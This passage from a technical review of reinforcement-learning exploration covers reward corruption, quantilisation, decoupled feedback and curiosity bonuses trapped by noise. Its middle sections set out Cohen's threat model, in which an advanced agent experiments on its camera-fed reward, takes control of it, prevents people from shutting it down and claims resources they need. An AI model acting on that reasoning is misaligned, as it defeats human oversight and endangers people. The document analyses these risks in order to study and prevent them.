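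Practical learning algorithms have a similar tendency. Both Plaut and colleagues and *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) observe that most algorithms with formal regret guarantees essentially try all possible behaviours. The guarantees depend on the assumption that the agent can recover from any error. Plaut and colleagues explain that without this assumption, an untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, so both trying it and neglecting it are risky. A corrupting action can lead to both at once. If T works, the true reward falls to 0, but the agent sees only the observed reward, which rises to 1.

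### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

The theorem also doesn't apply to agents without the guarantee, such as AIXI and other Bayesian reward maximisers. Cohen, Catt and Hutter give a numerical example of how such an agent can rationally stop exploring. It has a safe action that always gives a reward of 1/2 and an uncertain one that gives 0 at first but may give 1 from some unknown step i on. The agent assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to this never happening, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The discount factor is 0.9.

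At step 0, the uncertain action has a 1/4 chance of paying 1 immediately and forever. If it pays 0, the agent can return to the safe action, which is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 because the first step earned nothing. Trying it once is therefore worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

compared with 0.5 for never trying it. The agent must explore early in its life.

Now suppose that the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the action will never pay rises to 102/103. Another attempt is worth at most

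(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 = 0.455.

This upper limit assumes that the attempt succeeds at once in every environment where the action ever works, and it is still below 0.5, so the agent never tries again. By the same calculation, a failed attempt as early as step 9 would make the agent stop trying. If the action starts to work at step 500, the agent will miss half of the attainable reward from then on.

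If the uncertain action is an attempt to take over the reward channel, this agent may try it early and then stop permanently. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to keep trying, because it can't rule out an environment where the next attempt succeeds. Cohen, Catt and Hutter think it is reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk is too high.

A participant in the *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* discussion asked why the paper doesn't recommend Bayesian optimality instead. The author replied that almost every policy is optimal under some prior, so knowing only that an agent is Bayes-optimal, we can predict little about how much it will explore. He thought a Bayesian agent strikes a better balance between learning and safety than an asymptotically optimal one, but not necessarily the right balance. He preferred to leave exploration to a person or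 another trusted agent.

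## Can more exploration tell the agent which rewards are corrupt?

Trying actions that corrupt the reward might be worth the risk if the agent learned from them which rewards to distrust. A robot that tried the shower could then conclude that its sensor fails there and go back to the housework. Most of the agents in the previous sections can't learn this, because their hypotheses are only about what they will observe.

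Adding hypotheses about the true reward doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the robot considers one world in which its designers want it to stand in the shower and another in which the water short-circuits the sensor. It would observe a reward of 1 at every step in either world, so the relative probabilities of the two never change. If the robot initially believes a short circuit is three times as likely as approval, it will still believe that after a million showers. The information gain on this question is always zero, so even an agent that seeks information has no reason to keep studying the shower.

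Observed rewards can still change the robot's beliefs about true rewards, but only through its prior assumptions about how the two relate. If it assumes that sensors usually work, it will take an observed reward of 1 as evidence that the true reward is 1.

### Two worlds with the same history

Everitt and colleagues prove that no way of learning or exploring can overcome this problem without some assumption about corruption. They measure regret in true reward, not observed reward, and define worst-case regret as a policy's highest regret in any environment in a given class. Their "No Free Lunch" theorem covers a class with every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. In this class, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

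The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. Where the original has a true reward of Ṙ(s), the mirror image has 1 − Ṙ(s). Its corruption function reverses this flip and then corrupts the result as before, so that C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x). The observed reward in the mirror image is then

C⁻(s, 1 − Ṙ(s)) = C(s, Ṙ(s)),

which is exactly the observed reward in the original. The agent receives the same percepts with the same probabilities in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both.

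Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 in the kitchen. In the original environment, the true rewards are 0 in the shower and 0.6 in the kitchen. In the mirror image, they are 1 and 0.4. If the robot spends k of 100 steps in the shower, its regret is 0.6k in the original and 0.6(100 − k) in the mirror image. The two add up to 60, so one of them must be at least 30, which is half of what the robot would lose by always choosing the wrong room.

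The general proof starts from the environment where the best and worst attainable total rewards differ most. The policy's regret there and its regret in the mirror-image environment add up to this difference, so one of them must be at least half the difference.

The factor of one half understates the problem when there are many states. If the robot can move freely between ten rooms, the class includes an environment with the same observed rewards where the true reward is 1 in the room the robot visits least and 0 in all the others. The robot then misses at least 90 per cent of the attainable reward. Visiting every room a thousand times doesn't help, because the theorem applies to every policy.

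Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since an agent can learn nothing about true reward from observed reward if any corruption is possible. If the robot leaves the shower to bake cakes, the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one. They therefore ask what assumptions would help.

### Two corrupt states are enough

In some of their examples, observed reward differs greatly from true reward, so they don't assume that the two are always close. Instead, they assume that the designers have made some states safe, such as the laboratory, and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, in which the agent can reach any state from any other and stay wherever it likes, and high rewards are common. At least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least 90 per cent have 0.1 or more, and so on.

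Everitt and colleagues then examine two Bayesian agents, one that maximises expected observed reward and one that maximises expected true reward, using the observed reward only as evidence. Even under all these assumptions, both agents have a worst-case long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step in some classes of environments, where n is the number of risky states, so the regret is 0.99 with 100 risky states.

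For example, suppose six states have observed rewards of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. The first agent visits them all and settles in the sixth. But the sixth state may have a true reward of only 1/6, while the first state, with an observed reward of 1/6, has a true reward of 1. Although only two states are corrupt, the agent would then earn 5/6 less per step, forever, than it would in the first state.

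The second agent also prefers one state, given its prior and the six rewards it has seen. Whichever state it prefers, the class contains an environment with the same observed rewards in which that state's true reward is 1/6 and another state's is 1. The agent can't tell that it is in this environment, so it makes the same choice there. The proof requires the agent to prefer a single state, which it does under almost every prior.

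This result covers the worst case. The second agent earns as much true reward as any policy can when averaged over its own prior, so it may do well if its prior is accurate. The proof also gives all the safe states the lowest reward, so the agent has no good alternative to the risky ones. The result shows that treating reward as evidence is not enough to protect such agents, but it doesn't show that they usually fail.

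### Asking in the kitchen about the shower

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If a state falsely shows a high reward, the agent can't detect the error from anything it observes elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues propose "decoupled" feedback, in which the agent receives a report at each step on the reward of a randomly chosen state, which may not be the one it is in. Whether the report is corrupt depends on where the agent is, not on which state the report describes. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea, and the wet sensor wouldn't affect the answer.

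In a small example, two states each have a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt.

| Feedback | What the agent observes | Possible true rewards (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 in state 1; 1 in state 2 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | in both states, reports of 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2 | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, a single corrupt state can explain three different pairs of true rewards. With decoupled feedback, any pair other than (0, 1) would mean that both states were corrupt. The same reasoning rules out the flipped rewards in the No Free Lunch proof, which would require false reports almost everywhere. Without a limit on how many states could be corrupt, the impossibility result still holds, because all the reports might be wrong in a consistent way.

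Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward if, for each state, it can get a report of that state's reward from a safe state or from more than 2q different states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. In the second case, the agent takes a majority vote. For example, if at most three states are corrupt, at least four of seven reports are correct. The regret per step of the Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward then goes to zero.

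Exploration helps here because the agent has to visit different states to collect independent reports. The proof uses a random walk and bounds the expected time to learn all the rewards by 4D · A^(2D) · S³ steps. S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and D is the expected travel time between the two states furthest apart. With ten states, four actions and D = 2, the bound is about two million steps, though a more efficient explorer should need far fewer.

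Several existing methods provide feedback of this kind. An agent can learn values from stories, which may describe any state and be available in many places. It can also receive occasional careful evaluations from a person back in the laboratory. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the reward by watching a person act, is a borderline case because the person's actions mainly reveal the value of nearby states. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which such an agent misreads the person's actions in one state, concludes that the person wants to be there, and stays there forever.

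The proofs assume that the agent always knows which state it is in and that its actions can't change the corruption function. A delusion box violates both assumptions. The agent could use it to rewrite all reports, including those about the shower. Everitt and colleagues leave this case open.

### Choosing at random among the good states

When only ordinary feedback is available, an agent can limit the damage by not always seeking the highest observed reward. Everitt and colleagues adapt Jessica Taylor's idea of quantilisation. Their agent moves at random until it has visited every state, then picks a random state from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

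Suppose that at most 4 of 100 states are corrupt and δ is 0.8. Under the assumption that high rewards are common, at least 20 states reach the threshold. Even if all 4 corrupt states are among them, the agent has an 80 per cent chance of picking an uncorrupted one and getting a true reward of at least 0.8. Its expected true reward is therefore at least 0.64 per step, whereas an agent that maximises observed reward could end up with almost no true reward.

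For N states in general, the guarantee is

δ · (1 − q / ((1 − δ)N)).

A higher threshold increases the reward from honest states but leaves fewer of them to dilute the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which limits regret to 1 − (1 − √(q/N))² per step. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the limit is about 0.06.

The quantiliser is certain to discover every corrupt state, because it visits them all before it chooses. Choosing at random makes it less likely to settle on one. This helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximiser prefers. If they occurred at random, choosing at random would have no advantage over maximising.

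Random exploration doesn't have the same effect. Everitt and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a non-corrupt state with a reward just below 1, and many others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and occasionally takes a random one ends up in the corrupt state almost every time. A quantiliser with a threshold of 0.5 or less picks each state half the time.

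With the three levers, a quantiliser with a threshold of 0.6 would choose between W and T at random if T showed a 1, for an expected true reward of 0.3 per step. Quantilisation offers little protection when there is only one honest alternative. It is also hard to apply in more complex environments, because an agent there can rarely collect high reward by staying in one state. Everitt and colleagues define a version that chooses among policies that earn their reward in different states, but they consider it impractical because of the data and computation it needs.

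The reward a quantiliser gives up depends on the task. In the boat race, circling scored only about 20 per cent more than a winning strategy, so an agent willing to accept that loss could choose from many ways of winning. An agent that could seize its reward channel and get far more reward than the task offers would have to give up much more.

### A million steps on a grid

Everitt and colleagues tested these agents in a simulated grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. The researchers ran each agent 100 times for a million steps.

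They compared quantilisers with two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term reward from each action. One version took a random action on 10 per cent of its steps. The other, called softmax, chose actions at random but favoured those with higher estimates. The table shows average true reward per step.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
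| Q-learning, 10% random actions | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

The first agent kept exploring for a million steps and still spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Its observed reward was very high, about 0.92. The softmax agent explored more and had a lower observed reward, about 0.67, but the extra exploration gained it very little true reward.

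The quantilisers did much better on average, but their results varied widely between runs. At all three thresholds, only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile qualify, and in each run the agent draws one of these once and stays on it. A fair draw should therefore give an average true reward of about 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goal tiles are close to these values. With one goal tile, the two higher thresholds gave far less than 0.45, and the paper doesn't explain why.

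The grid also doesn't satisfy the assumption behind the regret bound, because at least 20 of its 25 tiles have a reward of only 0.1. The experiment illustrates how quantilisation works but doesn't test the theorem.

### An experiment on the reward channel

The agents on the grid come across a corrupt tile while looking for reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent would have a reason to test the reward channel deliberately. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) had already warned that reinforcement learning gives agents an incentive to gain power so they can intervene in their own reward.

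Michael Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. In the "distal" model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the "proximal" model, it equals the number in the camera's image. Both models fit the data perfectly because the two numbers have always matched.

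The agent can separate the models by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If its reward matches the paper, the distal model is wrong, and the agent has reason to control what the camera sees, whatever happens to the world. No experiment of this kind could rule out the proximal model, because the reward does pass through the camera. As Cohen and colleagues put it, the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied its designers, and "no observation can refute that".

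The experiment is a reward-corrupting action. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 0.1, the experiment is as informative as the first pull of lever T, but what the agent learns about is what determines the observed reward. It learns that the number on the paper differs from the number on the box, which its designers would call corruption, but an agent that maximises reward would conclude that the box doesn't matter.

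Cohen gives six assumptions in the interview:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one from the start.
4. Experiments that separate the two models are cheap.
5. If the agent has a wide enough range of actions, it is probably possible for it to gain lasting control over its reward.
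6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent in a game that it is possible to win.

The first four lead to discovery, and the last two make adoption dangerous. Cohen argues that secretly editing a memory cell would be a poor long-term plan, because people would notice and shut the agent down. An agent that wants maximum reward for as long as possible would try to prevent that, and would keep using resources to make its reward slightly more secure. People need some of those resources for things such as growing food. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, concludes that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

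Cohen describes cases where the assumptions fail. A chess program's experience fits a simple model in which winning gives reward. The rival model has to include a planet and a computer that simulates the game, so the program would have no reason to think it plausible. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards may find no experiment worthwhile, just as the plain Bayesian agent never pulls T at a discount factor of 0.9. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

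One interviewer suggested holding up the paper during training and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would need some signal for this, such as a button. The proximal model could then become "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which still fits all the data. He thought enough of these complications might make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider, and said he would like to see research on this.

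The argument doesn't depend on an exploration bonus, because the agent runs the experiment to get more reward later. A bonus for information gain makes the fourth assumption less important. BayesExp tries T even at a discount factor of 0.9, although it expects to lose reward by doing so. Another approach is to change the agent's incentives. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies when tampering is an instrumental goal for an agent.

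### Do trained agents aim at reward?

The main objection, which Alex Turner makes in *Reward is not the optimization target*, is that an agent trained with rewards need not want reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. For example, an agent trained to eat pizza would be a reward optimizer if it preferred getting the reward without any pizza to eating pizza without the reward. Turner argues that training might instead produce an agent that wants pizza.

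An interviewer on Hear This Idea compared this to breeding dogs. If a breeder always chooses the dog that performs best at a task, later generations may become very good at it without any dog learning that someone was selecting them. An agent like this would have no reason to put a piece of paper in front of the camera.

Cohen gave two answers. First, some tasks require an agent to work out its goal as it goes along. To do well at a series of unfamiliar video games, each played 50 times, an agent must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of its goal. It can then interfere with that observation, whether or not we call it reward. Second, he found it implausible that an agent could become far better than any person at getting reward in general without trying to. He accepted that a chess program might "just want to win", but in his terms this describes an agent with an enormous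 bias towards the distal model.

The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of agent. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Cohen's argument concerns agents that plan with a model of where their reward comes from. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's counterclaim that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner's objection doesn't apply to AIXI, BayesExp or the other reward maximisers in the previous sections, because they maximise reward by definition.

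For trained agents, Cohen's first answer shows that some tasks require an agent to learn from a signal that resembles reward, but not that the agent would rather control the signal than succeed at the task. A person can use the score to learn how a new game works and still have no interest in editing the scoreboard. Cohen would describe such a person as biased towards the distal model, so the disagreement is about whether training gives agents the same bias. He doubts that training would do so by default once an agent needs a detailed model of computers and cameras for its work, because the proximal model then adds little complexity.

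### What a pull of T leaves open

Suppose the agent in the three-lever example also considers whether a 1 from T would be genuine, and its first pull of T shows a 1. It knows what the register will show from then on. Let p be the probability it assigns to the 1 being genuine. The true reward is 1 if the 1 is genuine and 0 otherwise.

If the agent maximises expected true reward, it compares p with the 0.6 it gets from W. At p = 0.7 it pulls T forever, and at p = 0.5 it goes back to W. Both explanations predict a 1 on every pull, so further pulls can't change p, and an information bonus gives the agent no reason to make them.

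A report from elsewhere could change p. Suppose that while the agent is pulling W, someone who is right nine times out of ten tells it that T has a true reward of 0. If p was 0.7, it falls to

0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.21,

and the agent goes back to W. It could even have asked before it first pulled T. Without such a report, its history of T is a series of ones, which fits a true reward of 0 as well as it fits a true reward of 1.

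## Why do curiosity bonuses in deep reinforcement learning get stuck on noise?

An exact information seeker ignores noise that it already understands, but to do so it must keep a probability for every environment it considers possible. No computer can do this for an agent that sees the world through a camera. Deep reinforcement learners instead use neural networks to estimate how surprising, informative or new an observation is. Many of these estimates are also high for random observations that can't teach the agent anything, so these agents are drawn to noise just as the entropy seekers are.

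### Five bonuses

The most common curiosity bonus uses a network f that takes the current image x_t and the agent's action a_t and predicts the next image, or usually a list of numbers that summarizes it, called its features φ(x_{t+1}). The bonus is the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) explain in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that this is a form of surprise. If the forecast is a bell curve of fixed width centered on the prediction, −log of the outcome's probability increases linearly with the squared error.

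The next table adds four alternatives. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) gives the formulas for the first three bonuses. The learning-progress formula is the simplest version of learning progress.

| Bonus | Formula |
|---|---|
| Prediction error (Pathak and colleagues, 2017) | ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖² |
| Random network distillation | ‖ĝ(x_{t+1}) − g(x_{t+1})‖² |
| Ensemble disagreement | variance of the predictions f₁(x_t, a_t), …, f_M(x_t, a_t) |
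| Pseudo-count | 1/√N̂(x_{t+1}) |
| Learning progress (Schmidhuber, 1991) | error before a training update − error after it |

Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks. The first, g, has random weights that never change and turns every image into a list of numbers. The second, ĝ, learns to reproduce those numbers. It does this well for images similar to those it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar image. Ensemble disagreement compares M networks that all learn to predict the same thing. Their predictions agree only where they have had enough data. The pseudo-count N̂, described in the first section, estimates how often the agent has in effect seen an image.

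These bonuses can be very effective. Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents never received the game score, yet they scored higher than random play in 70 or 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on the type of features used. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels. The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start, which they could already predict.

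### Noise and model error

Let y be the outcome the network has to predict, ŷ its prediction, and m the average of all the outcomes that could follow the current state and action. The expected squared error then has two parts:

E‖y − ŷ‖² = E‖y − m‖² + E‖m − ŷ‖².

Expanding the square also produces a term with (y − m) · (m − ŷ), but this averages to zero because the network makes its prediction before the new outcome arrives, and y − m is zero on average. The first part is noise, which learning can't reduce because it doesn't contain ŷ. The second part is model error, which shrinks as the prediction approaches m.

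Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, divide model error further into variance and bias. Variance is the error that comes from the particular data the network trained on, and more data reduces it. Bias is systematic error, which can persist if the network is too simple. They argue that a curious agent should seek out variance, but it can observe only the total error. Burda and colleagues add that a poor learning algorithm or information hidden from the agent can make outcomes just as unpredictable, even if the environment isn't truly random.

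The noise lever N makes the split easy to calculate. Suppose the agent represents each of the 16 symbols as a list of 16 numbers, with a 1 in that symbol's place and zeros elsewhere. The best possible prediction is 1/16 in every place, which has an expected squared error of

(15/16)² + 15 × (1/16)² = 0.9375.

If the agent predicts the average of the n symbols it has seen, its expected error is 0.9375 + 0.9375/n, where only the second term is model error.

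| Expected value for the next pull of N | After 1 pull | After 10 pulls | After 100 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1.875 | 1.031 | 0.947 |
| Model error alone | 0.938 | 0.094 | 0.009 |
| Learning progress | 0.469 | 0.009 | 0.0001 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error tries the tampering lever T until it can predict the number that T shows, then pulls N forever. An agent rewarded for learning progress soon stops pulling N. After the first pull, its remaining expected progress from N totals 0.9375, however long it continues. The prediction-error agent receives at least that much reward from every pull of N.

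### A television in the maze

Researchers had known about this weakness since Schmidhuber's work in 1991, and later named it after a television showing static. Burda and colleagues didn't see it in their game experiments, so they built an environment to demonstrate it, starting from a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It began in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. The agent never found the goal without a curiosity bonus, but typically learned to reach it every time with one.

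They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Earlier in the study, they had compared four types of features, looking for ones that stay the same during training (stable), contain few irrelevant details (compact) and preserve everything important (sufficient).

| Features | What the network has to predict | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
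|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | the image itself | yes | no | yes |
| Random features | the output of a network with fixed random weights | yes | maybe | maybe |
| Variational autoencoder | a short code from which another network can rebuild the image | no | yes | yes |
| Inverse-dynamics features | what reveals which action the agent took | no | yes | maybe |

The television experiment used only random and inverse-dynamics features, because pixels had done badly in every environment and the autoencoder was somewhat unstable. With both kinds of features, the television slowed learning drastically, but in some long runs the agent eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. Burda and colleagues give no figure for the slowdown and do not explain why those runs succeeded. One possible reason is that the agents were also rewarded for reaching the goal, so an agent that had reached it by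 chance had an incentive to leave the television. The experiment therefore shows that a switchable television can delay an agent for a long time, but not that it always traps the agent permanently.

### Why the remote control matters

Inverse-dynamics features were meant to filter out noise. A network learns to predict the agent's action from the images before and after it, and its features keep whatever helps with this prediction and can drop the rest. If a television flickers regardless of what the agent does, the flicker doesn't help predict the action, so the features can leave it out and it earns no bonus.

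A remote control removes this protection, because the filter removes what the agent can't influence, and the agent now influences when the channel changes. The change of picture is the best evidence that the agent pressed the channel button. To capture that change, the features must differ from one channel to the next, so they must carry some information about the picture. The agent can't predict which picture will appear, so its prediction error stays high.

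### Traps that nobody built

A television in a maze is an artificial test, but Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a similar trap in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks. Whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back, the banks reappear in random places. The car can also drop dynamite, which explodes at times the agent can't predict. An agent rewarded only for prediction error in inverse-dynamics features kept driving in and out of mazes while dropping dynamite.

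This behaviour earned a high score because banks sometimes reappeared right on top of the car. As the score rose, the car covered far less of the maze. A version of the agent that discounted noise covered more of the maze but scored poorly. Judging exploration by game score, as many studies do, would have ranked the agent that explored less above the one that explored more.

In another experiment by Burda and colleagues, curious agents controlled both sides in Pong. Their rallies became so long that the game software broke down and began to cycle through random background colours. The experiment shows that curiosity can take agents into states that the designers never considered, and an agent might discover a fault in its reward channel in the same way. It doesn't show that the agents were seeking the colours, since long rallies had earned a bonus before the breakdown.

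### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues designed "aleatoric mapping agents" to estimate the noise and deduct it from the bonus. Their network produces two outputs, a prediction and an estimate σ̂² of how far the outcome is likely to be from it. For a squared error e², training minimises

e²/(2σ̂²) + (λ/2) · log σ̂².

A large σ̂² makes the first term smaller but the second larger, so a high estimate helps only where the network's errors are large. The best estimate is σ̂² = E/λ, where E is the average squared error. The agent's bonus is e² − ησ̂², averaged over all parts of the observation, where η is a constant. When λ and η are both 1, the average bonus from noise is zero once the network has learned to estimate the noise's variance.

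In a first test, the network saw pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary prediction-error bonus stayed much higher for the random pairs, while the corrected bonus became equal for both kinds of pair. In a second test, agents in a grid of four or six rooms had an action that filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. The ordinary curious agent visited far fewer states than it did without this action, but the corrected agent was almost unaffected.

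In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, an added action replaced the next game frame with photographs from a standard image collection. With this action available, the corrected agent greatly outperformed ordinary pixel prediction and also did better than inverse-dynamics features and RND. RND had avoided such traps in earlier work but remained vulnerable when the trap contained many new images. Without the photographs, however, RND and inverse-dynamics features did better than the corrected agent.

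In these two games η was 2, and the bonus could go below zero. Since λ was 1, fully learned noise earned E − 2E = −E on average, which gave the agent a reason to avoid the photographs rather than just ignore them. The deduction could also deter an agent from something it could still learn, because σ̂² reflects the network's average error from all causes. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to separate noise cleanly from model error, and that its estimates may become less reliable in unfamiliar parts of the environment.

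### Remembering past surprises

In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) leave the predictor as it is and add a memory of its errors. They treat a surprise as the whole difference between prediction and outcome, not just its size. A second network tries to reconstruct each surprise, using similar surprises from earlier in the same episode. The bonus is the reconstruction error, so even a large prediction error earns only a small bonus if it follows a familiar pattern.

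Le and colleagues tested RND with the memory in a maze where the agent carries the television. At any step the agent can choose to watch it and see a new image of white noise. Finding a red box gives a reward of 1. RND with the memory reached an average return of about 0.9, roughly 25 per cent better than RND alone, while an agent with no curiosity bonus reached 0.85. The memory therefore turned a harmful bonus into a slightly helpful one, but noise still received the highest bonus of all the observations they compared.

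A gridworld with lava and no television gave a similar result. The agent without a bonus scored 78 out of 100, while the RND agent scored only 25 because unpredictable states near the lava attracted it and it died there. The memory raised the RND agent's score to 71, still below the agent with no bonus. An agent whose predictor used inverse-dynamics features improved from 56 to 85 with the memory.

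### Paying for improvement

Learning Progress Monitoring, the method that Hou and colleagues propose, returns to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement. They measure error on a logarithmic scale and add a second network that learns what error the previous version of the predictor would have been expected to make. The bonus is

expected log error of the previous version − log error of the current version.

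On static, both versions are wrong by about the same amount, so the bonus averages zero. The agent only has to judge whether its errors are getting smaller, not whether an error is noise.

Hou and colleagues prove, under a simplified model of the noise, that the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero whenever the information gain is zero. They call the bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but their inequality sets only a minimum, so it doesn't rule out a large bonus for a small gain.

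In the test with handwritten digits, the bonus for both kinds of pair fell to zero after about 150 steps. The aleatoric mapping agent's bonus took about 400 steps, and the agent favoured the random pairs until then. In a three-room maze with 2,176 possible positions, the method visited the most positions when one wall showed static (1,434) and when standing still brought up a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, another method, which rewards images far from those already seen in the episode, did slightly better.

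Their most detailed comparison uses a simulated car in a valley. In the noisy version, the agent has an extra control that freezes the car and replaces its readings with random numbers. The table shows the share of possible states each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
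| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Prediction error, inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least when noise was added, but without noise it was well behind two of the other methods. With noise, it led ensemble disagreement by less than the standard deviation of its own results (14.6 percentage points). The aleatoric mapping agent's poor result is surprising given its success in the gridworld. It explored little even without noise, so the method may transfer badly to this task or need different settings.

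### Disagreement along a planned path

An ensemble deals with noise in another way. If several networks have seen enough static, they all predict the same average grey, and their disagreement disappears although each of them is still wrong about every frame. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, build on this with a bonus they call Conditional Information Gain. Their agent plans by imagining what would happen over the next 15 steps. Rewarding disagreement separately at each step could lead it to plan 15 visits to the same puzzling corridor, although one visit might answer most of its questions. The new bonus for step t is

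log(D_t + s − R_t),

where D_t is the disagreement among five networks, s is an estimate of the noise level, and R_t is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps of the plan would already account for.

For example, suppose that s is 1 and the disagreement is 4 at each of two steps. The bonus for the first step is log 5, or 1.61 with natural logarithms. If the networks disagree in exactly the same way at the second step, R is 4²/(4 + 1) = 3.2 and the bonus falls to log 1.8, or 0.59. If the second disagreement is unrelated to the first, the bonus is 1.61 again. When all the networks agree, the bonus is log 1 = 0, whether the agent sees a blank wall or well-understood static.

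Joseph and colleagues tested the bonus with distractors that let the agent control when the picture changed but not what it changed to. In two gridworld tasks, the floor changed to random colours whenever the agent used its "drop" action, which served no purpose there. In a third, the same action changed the colour of an orb. In a maze for a four-legged robot, the walls changed colour whenever one of the agent's control signals passed a threshold. In a button puzzle, pressing the centre button changed the appearance of the robot arm.

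On the three gridworld tasks with distractors, success fell to almost zero for RND, prediction error in inverse-dynamics features, and three bonuses for varied or novel states. Conditional Information Gain and Plan2Explore, an earlier method that rewards plain ensemble disagreement, still succeeded, and Conditional Information Gain did better on every task. In the robot maze, Conditional Information Gain kept nearly all the coverage it had achieved without distractors, while Plan2Explore lost some.

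The puzzle was an exception, in that the distractor had little effect on most methods, including RND. Combining Plan2Explore with a novelty bonus gave the best result. Joseph and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for this. They tested only agents that plan over short imagined sequences, and the calculation needs much more compute for long ones.

They describe ensembles as immune to such distractors "by construction", but this is too strong for networks with limited data, which must train on a lot of static before their predictions converge on its average. Plan2Explore lost coverage in the robot maze, and ensemble disagreement lost a third of its coverage in Hou and colleagues' experiment with the car. A changing picture may also make the rest of the environment harder to learn, which would hurt even an agent that was not drawn to it.

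### What still attracts which agent

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) describes the "infinite TV problem", in which a distractor defeats count bonuses and RND. The distractor is a television with infinitely many channels, all unique and none useful, so a bonus for novelty never runs out.

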